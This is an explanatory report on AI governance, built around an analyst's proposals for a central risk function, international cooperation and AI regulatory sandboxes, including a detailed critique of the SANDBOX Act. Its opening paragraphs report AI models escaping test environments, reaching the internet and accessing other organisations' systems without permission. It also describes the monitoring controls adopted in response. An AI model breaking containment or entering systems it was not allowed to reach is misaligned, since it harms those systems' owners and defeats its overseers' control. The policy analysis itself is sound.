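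In 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during evaluations and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

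These incidents are difficult for a system that regulates uses of AI. The models were still being tested, so rules for AI in banking or medicine would not have made the companies contain them better. Hacking laws protect the organisations whose systems the models entered, but they generally punish people who break in intentionally. The government could treat testing as a "use", but it would then be regulating how companies develop models, which Nabil wanted to avoid.

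Nabil's central risk function could have helped by collecting the companies' reports, noticing that they had similar problems and warning Congress. That warning would have depended on companies reporting their own failures. The function could not have ordered a company to stop testing or improve its security. Its job would be to recommend the most suitable regulator, but no regulator has the necessary powers, so Congress would still have to pass a law.

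In 2023, Nabil also wrote that a central risk function would ease public concern about "overhyped threats to human existence from superintelligent AI systems", which he put "at least several decades away". The 2025 version leaves out this sentence. By September 2026, according to Basu, Anthropic was warning investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

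### Japan and Switzerland

Nabil recommended studying Japan and Switzerland as well as Britain, but he wrote little about either in his comments to the White House. He described Japan's approach as light-touch and principles-based, and linked it to the country's slow growth and ageing population. He noted that a Japanese policy document had contributed to the OECD's AI principles. His main point about Switzerland was that it wanted a flexible approach, and he cited government documents from 2019 and 2020.

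Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, two months after Nabil's comments. The Act sets out basic principles and creates an AI headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate policy across the government. Companies are supposed to cooperate, and the government can investigate problems and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. This is close to what Nabil wanted from Congress, although the headquarters consists of ministers rather than independent experts.

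In February 2025, a month before Nabil wrote, the Swiss government changed its plans and decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The government plans to make most of the necessary changes sector by sector, which also fits his advice, but he did not mention the decision.

### Work with allies and international bodies

Nabil wanted the US to work more closely with its allies through joint declarations, executive agreements and shared research. He praised the 2020 US-UK declaration on AI research and the Atlantic Declaration of 2023, a wider economic agreement between the two countries. He also saw the EU as a partner, despite objecting to its AI law, and suggested working with it through the existing transatlantic council on trade and technology.

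Nabil thought the US had less influence than it could have in the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that promotes responsible AI. He argued that if it participated more, it could influence technical standards and promote rules that encourage innovation. Many developing countries look to international bodies for advice because they have few AI experts of their own, so these bodies' recommendations can spread widely. The two organisations agreed in July 2024 to merge their AI work, but he still described them separately in his 2025 comments.

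Nabil sent his advice at a bad time. A month earlier, in February 2025, the US and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

### Washington since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, included several things Nabil had asked for, such as regulatory sandboxes, better scientific data for AI research and a larger American role in promoting innovation-friendly rules abroad. It also assigned a federal centre to test advanced models for national-security risks, which is part of what a central risk function would do. But it did not propose that Congress write general AI principles into law. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments on the plan, so the similarities don't show that Nabil influenced it.

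Republicans concentrated on stopping state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium tried again that November, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). After Trump's December order, the White House released a framework for legislation in March 2026. Crowdfund Insider's *President Trump Introduces National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework Aiming for Federal Oversight* (2026) lists its six objectives, which include protecting children, respecting intellectual property and preventing censorship. The objectives are mostly policy goals, whereas Nabil wanted principles that regulators could apply to particular AI systems.

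In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in the House of Representatives. According to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, it would have put existing federal AI programmes into statute, frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Like Nabil, its sponsors wanted a statutory national framework, but the audits would have regulated model developers directly.

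House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, Bullis (2026) wrote in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

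Trump then turned to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use
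- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord also says companies should make sure their models don't hack other systems, so it covers the incidents that rules for particular uses would have missed. But it is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows for later laws. Nabil wanted industry to help shape the rules, but he also wanted regulators who could enforce them.

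In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It is the closest federal equivalent to Nabil's central risk function. But Congress did not create it, so a later president could easily close it. Its leaders are also political appointees, whereas Nabil wanted scientists and independent experts to take part.

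On 3 December, the task force and the companies set the first deadlines under the accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the standards for their internal controls are not due until January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before agreeing on what the auditors should check. The accord gives the government no legal power to penalise a company that misses a deadline.

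## Regulatory sandboxes for AI

Nabil wanted regulators to see how a rule works in practice before deciding whether to keep it, and he thought sandboxes were a good way to do this. The idea comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first sandbox for financial technology (fintech) in 2016. More than 50 jurisdictions have followed.

### How a sandbox works

Suppose a company has written software that fills in divorce papers, in a state where only lawyers can provide this service. A sandbox test might go like this:

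1. The company applies. It describes the software, names the rule that stands in its way and explains how it will protect customers.
2. The regulator decides whether to admit it. Zurich's AI sandbox, for example, scores applicants on 11 criteria, including whether the project would teach officials something about regulation.
3. The two sides agree on terms. The regulator may waive the rule, speed up a licence or only give advice. It may also make the company tell customers that the product is on trial.
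4. The company serves real customers while the regulator watches the results, such as how many of the forms contain mistakes. Most fintech tests last between six months and two years.
5. The test ends, and the company has to follow the ordinary rules or stop selling the product.
6. The regulator uses the results to revise the rules for everyone. If the software worked well, any company could offer a similar service on the same terms.

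Nabil sees the last step as the purpose of a sandbox. Without it, the company has only had an advantage over similar firms that still had to follow the rule. He calls this advantage regulatory privilege, a term from Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020). It includes free advice and a better reputation as well as the waiver.

### What the participation figures show

Nabil (2022) counted the participants in sandboxes around the world for *How Regulatory Sandbox Programs Can Promote Technological Innovation and Consumer Welfare*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute study. Most of his figures are from November 2021.

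| Sandbox | Opened | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | 2016 | 223 |
| UK, FCA | 2016 | 150 |
| South Korea, fintech | 2019 | 118 |
| Utah, legal services | 2020 | 31 |
| Hawaii, digital currency | 2020 | 16 |
| Australia, two fintech programmes | 2016 and 2020 | 15 |
| Arizona, fintech | 2018 | 11 |
| Singapore, two fintech programmes | 2016 and 2019 | 8 |
| Nevada, fintech | 2020 | 0 |

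Florida, Wyoming and the five state insurance sandboxes had also admitted no participants. Nevada had received one application, which it rejected because the product was outside the agency's authority.

Market size explains some of the differences in the number of participants. London and Hong Kong are international financial centres, while Utah's former fintech sandbox let companies serve only people in Utah. But Hong Kong reported 20 times as many participants as Arizona, which has about the same population.

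The figures also don't all measure the same thing. Nabil's figure for China, about 120, comes from an article about sandbox projects. He may be wrong to describe Hong Kong's 223 participants as companies, because the regulator there usually reports trials, and one bank can run several.

Singapore had admitted fewer firms to its sandboxes than Arizona, yet Nabil later cited Singapore's as well designed. In his 2024 law-journal article, he warned against reading too much into the number of participating firms as a measure of success. He argued that a regulator can learn a lot from a few carefully chosen firms, although a very low number may indicate a problem with the programme.

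The same article claims that Utah's legal sandbox had admitted more participants than all the American fintech sandboxes combined. That is true only of the state programmes, which had 28 participants. A federal sandbox at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had another three, bringing the fintech total to 31, the same as Utah's.

Utah still did much better than most states, probably because its Supreme Court regulates lawyers and could waive the rule that kept other companies out. Most of the important financial rules are federal, so a state fintech sandbox has less to offer. Even the CFPB could not waive other federal agencies' rules. Nabil himself argued that companies have a reason to join when the regulator controls the rule that is blocking them, and this argument is more useful than the totals.

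These numbers don't measure what regulators learned. Hawaii is a better example of what Nabil wanted. It created its sandbox partly to find out whether digital-currency companies needed a state licence to transmit money, and in 2024 it dropped the requirement for all of them. This doesn't prove that customers are better off.

### Nabil's designs for AI sandboxes

In a 2022 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute on federal research, Nabil proposed a federal AI sandbox. He thought it might have to admit only "limited AI", meaning systems for well-defined tasks such as translation or medical diagnosis, and projects that could make measurable progress in one or two years. General-purpose models would fit badly into it. Restricting the sandbox to limited AI was a rule based on the technology of the time, and he criticised the EU Act for rules of that kind.

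He also noticed that a waiver is of little use to a university that has no plans to sell anything. He suggested giving participants some cloud computing power during the test, since many researchers need computers and data more than they need legal permission. This might attract applicants, but it would make the sandbox partly a research subsidy, and a regulator learns little about its rules from projects that those rules weren't hindering.

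An AI product can fall under several regulators, so someone has to decide who runs the sandbox. The UK white paper set out four sandbox models, and Nabil rated them in his response to the British government in June 2023. He returned to the question in 2024 and 2025.

| Model | 2023, for the UK | 2024, for governments in general | 2025, for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sector, one regulator | Somewhat supports innovation | Good for a first pilot | An option for medical devices |
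| Several sectors, one regulator | Somewhat prevents innovation | Good for a first pilot | No longer suggested |
| One sector, several regulators | Somewhat supports innovation | A later step | Necessary for finance |
| Several sectors, several regulators | Strongly supports innovation | A later step, alongside sector sandboxes | No longer suggested |

Nabil's view of multi-sector sandboxes changed. In 2023 he thought that putting one regulator in charge of several sectors would hold back innovation, but a year later he recommended it as a simple way to start, citing Spain. He also wanted the US to have both a general sandbox and specialised ones. By October 2025 he was asking only for sector-specific sandboxes. He didn't explain the change. He was responding to a bill that would put the White House in charge, so he may still accept a general sandbox that several regulators run together.

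Nabil consistently thought specialised sandboxes produce better evidence than general ones. A general sandbox might admit one school-grading program, one medical device and one parking system, which is too few of each to base rules on. Zurich instead runs separate projects on subjects such as automated grading and drone inspections. It also gives participants data, which helps with the problem he noticed in 2022.

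Norway's data-protection authority runs a sandbox without waivers. The authority advises companies on privacy law for three to six months and publishes what it learns, so other firms benefit too. Nabil praised the sandbox for attracting good applicants and noted that it had improved the authority's understanding of the law. But he thought companies might lose interest in sandboxes that don't offer waivers.

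In 2023, Singapore launched an AI sandbox whose participants help develop common tests for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Nabil wrote that it had admitted only large technology companies, but his footnote also lists a bank, accounting firms and small AI companies. The project doesn't test products against existing rules, so it is hardly a regulatory sandbox in his usual sense. Unlike most of his other examples, it deals directly with general-purpose models.

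### Reciprocal sandboxes

Nabil also wanted countries to open their sandboxes to each other's companies. A firm in a British sandbox, for example, could get automatic or easier admission to one in Zurich and take advice from both regulators. He suggested such agreements to American states in 2022, to Britain in 2023 and to the EU in 2024. He knew of no government that had signed one for AI, and he acknowledged that those between American states and foreign regulators might face a constitutional challenge.

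Financial regulators have tried something similar, with poor results. In October 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, an international group of regulators, invited firms to test products in several countries. Hilary Allen reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network had not run a second round when she wrote.

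Firms in that trial had to meet the entry criteria of every country where they wanted to test. Nabil's plan would remove some of this work, but only if regulators trusted each other's choices. A company would still have to comply with two sets of laws, which Nabil saw as a reason to offer joint advice. Advice is probably the easiest part to share, because neither country has to waive anything.

### The SANDBOX Act

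Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a waiver of federal rules that hold back its use of AI. OSTP would send the request to the agencies responsible for those rules, which would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume it did not object. The waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance, but not the statutes behind them.

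Cruz argued that if the US doesn't lead in AI, the values built into it will not be American, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told senators that sandboxes give companies clarity and prevent "balkanized rulemaking", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. Congress could make successful waivers permanent, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*.

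Nabil pointed out in 2022 that the CFPB could not waive other agencies' rules. The bill would solve this problem. One application would go to every agency involved. Customers could still sue for damages, and companies would have to report any harm within 72 hours.

In his October 2025 brief, Nabil nevertheless found five faults with the bill and proposed a reform for each. The first was that the bill aims to encourage AI products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, but doesn't mention helping regulators learn. Nabil wanted Congress to make improving the rules the main aim and design everything else around it. He warned that a future administration might close a sandbox that looked like a way around the rules. The CFPB had already let its own sandbox lapse under President Biden and announced its return under President Trump.

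Nabil also objected to giving the White House so much control. Agencies would make the first decision, but a company refused a waiver could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule the agency. The director could even request waivers himself and then decide the appeal if an agency refused. OSTP is not a regulator, and it knows less about medical devices than the Food and Drug Administration does. Nabil proposed letting agencies run sandboxes in their own sectors, with a formal process for cooperation where several share responsibility.

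Nabil complained about the length of waivers, but he mistakenly wrote that they could last up to 12 years. The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) limits them to ten years, made up of an initial two years and up to four two-year renewals. The whole programme would run for 12 years. NCLC's *Letter Opposing S.2750*, from consumer groups, correctly describes waivers of "up to a decade".

Ten years is still far longer than the one to two years, with a few months' flexibility, that Nabil recommended. OSTP would also have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had changed significantly or the company had broken its agreement, so it could not refuse simply because it had already learned enough. Nabil wanted narrow waivers, and only for rules that seriously hinder a test. He had become stricter about time limits since 2022, when he told state legislatures not to set any and to let regulators and companies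 agree on the length of a test.

Nabil's criticism of the selection process is partly unfair. He wrote that the bill lacks clear eligibility requirements and selection criteria, but it does contain some. Applicants need a business in the US or a plan to establish one, and agencies have to weigh the benefits of each project against risks to health, property and fair trading. OSTP would also have to publish its criteria for assessing these risks and invite public comments.

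The bill would count greater efficiency in the applicant's own business as a benefit, and it wouldn't require agencies to consider whether they would learn anything from a test. Nabil wanted public criteria that favour projects likely to produce useful evidence. He also wanted to admit foreign companies, which the bill would allow only if they set up a business in the US.

Nabil's last complaint was that the bill has no "meaningful mechanism" for turning results into better rules. OSTP would recommend changes to Congress once a year, and Congress could vote on them under a faster procedure. He thought this too slow and too political. He wanted agencies to review the evidence regularly, publish reports and revise their own rules. Formal rulemaking is also slow, so his approach might not be faster.

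A bigger weakness is that the yearly recommendations mainly cover rules that companies have managed without. If a test revealed a new danger, no agency would have to write a new rule. The bill does let OSTP open some waivers to any company that meets the conditions, which would reduce regulatory privilege, though companies would still have to apply. Nabil overlooked this when he wrote that only firms admitted to the sandbox would benefit.

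Progressive groups also oppose the bill. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* describes it as a mechanism for "broad federal deregulation". The bill's definitions somewhat support this view because they cover any production method that uses AI even in part. A factory with AI-controlled machines could request a waiver from a workplace-safety rule unrelated to AI, though the agency could refuse if the risks outweighed the benefits.

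### Do sandboxes work?

Allen, a law professor at American University whose earlier work Nabil cites, thinks a decade of fintech sandboxes has produced little evidence in their favour. The best-known study, by Giulio Cornelli and other economists, found that British firms raised more money after joining the FCA's sandbox. But investors may have treated admission as a sign of the FCA's approval, which would be a form of regulatory privilege. The study also doesn't show whether customers benefited or regulation improved.

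Allen doubts that regulators learn as much as supporters claim. Companies choose whether to apply, so regulators learn little about firms that already follow the rules or firms that deny the rules apply to them. Officials may also start to want the companies in their sandbox to succeed. Temporary exemptions can last, too. Allen cites research by Doug Sarro, who found that Canadian regulators kept special arrangements for cryptocurrency platforms long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox.

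Nabil's design rules address some of these concerns. Short, narrow waivers limit a company's advantage. Published criteria make favouritism harder, and a mix of companies, which Spain looks for in its AI sandbox, makes the evidence more representative. If regulators then change the rule for everyone, competitors benefit too. But these rules don't solve self-selection, because regulators can only choose among the firms that apply.

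Allen also questions whether anyone needs the waivers. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and researchers at Cambridge, which found that regulators could settle most questions without live tests. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the cost of a sandbox. Nabil partly agrees, since he recommends advice centres for companies and admires Norway's sandbox. But waivers make most sense when the law clearly forbids a company's product, as it did for many of the firms in Utah, because advice can't help in those cases.

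Her case against AI sandboxes also relies on doubts about whether generative AI is useful. She cites a model that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", among other examples. That example is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Her questions about who benefits and what regulators learn from sandboxes don't depend on these examples.

### Sandboxes in 2026

In June 2026, Congress Docket's tracking page, *SANDBOX Act* (2025), listed no action on the bill since the day Cruz introduced it, when it was referred to a committee. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that civil-rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate in August to remove AI sandbox provisions from another bill, the CLARITY Act, which is mainly about cryptocurrency markets.

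The EU's AI Act set a deadline of August 2026 for national sandboxes, but only one of the 27 member states had one running in May. Negotiators agreed that month to move the deadline to August 2027 and to let the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, The Regulatory Review reported.

The EU's sandboxes offer companies some relief from the rules, although Nabil wrote in 2024 that they appeared to offer none. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't receive an administrative fine for breaking the AI Act during the test, but it still has to pay for any damage it causes to other people. National authorities must send the AI Office annual reports on what they learn, but Nabil wanted stronger ways to compare the results and use them to change EU law.

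In October 2025 the British government proposed going further with an AI Growth Lab, in which companies could test products under temporarily relaxed rules. It asked whether to run the lab centrally or put a lead regulator in charge of each project, much the same choice that Nabil was writing about in Washington that month. The department that made the proposal no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the lab had admitted any companies by December 2026.
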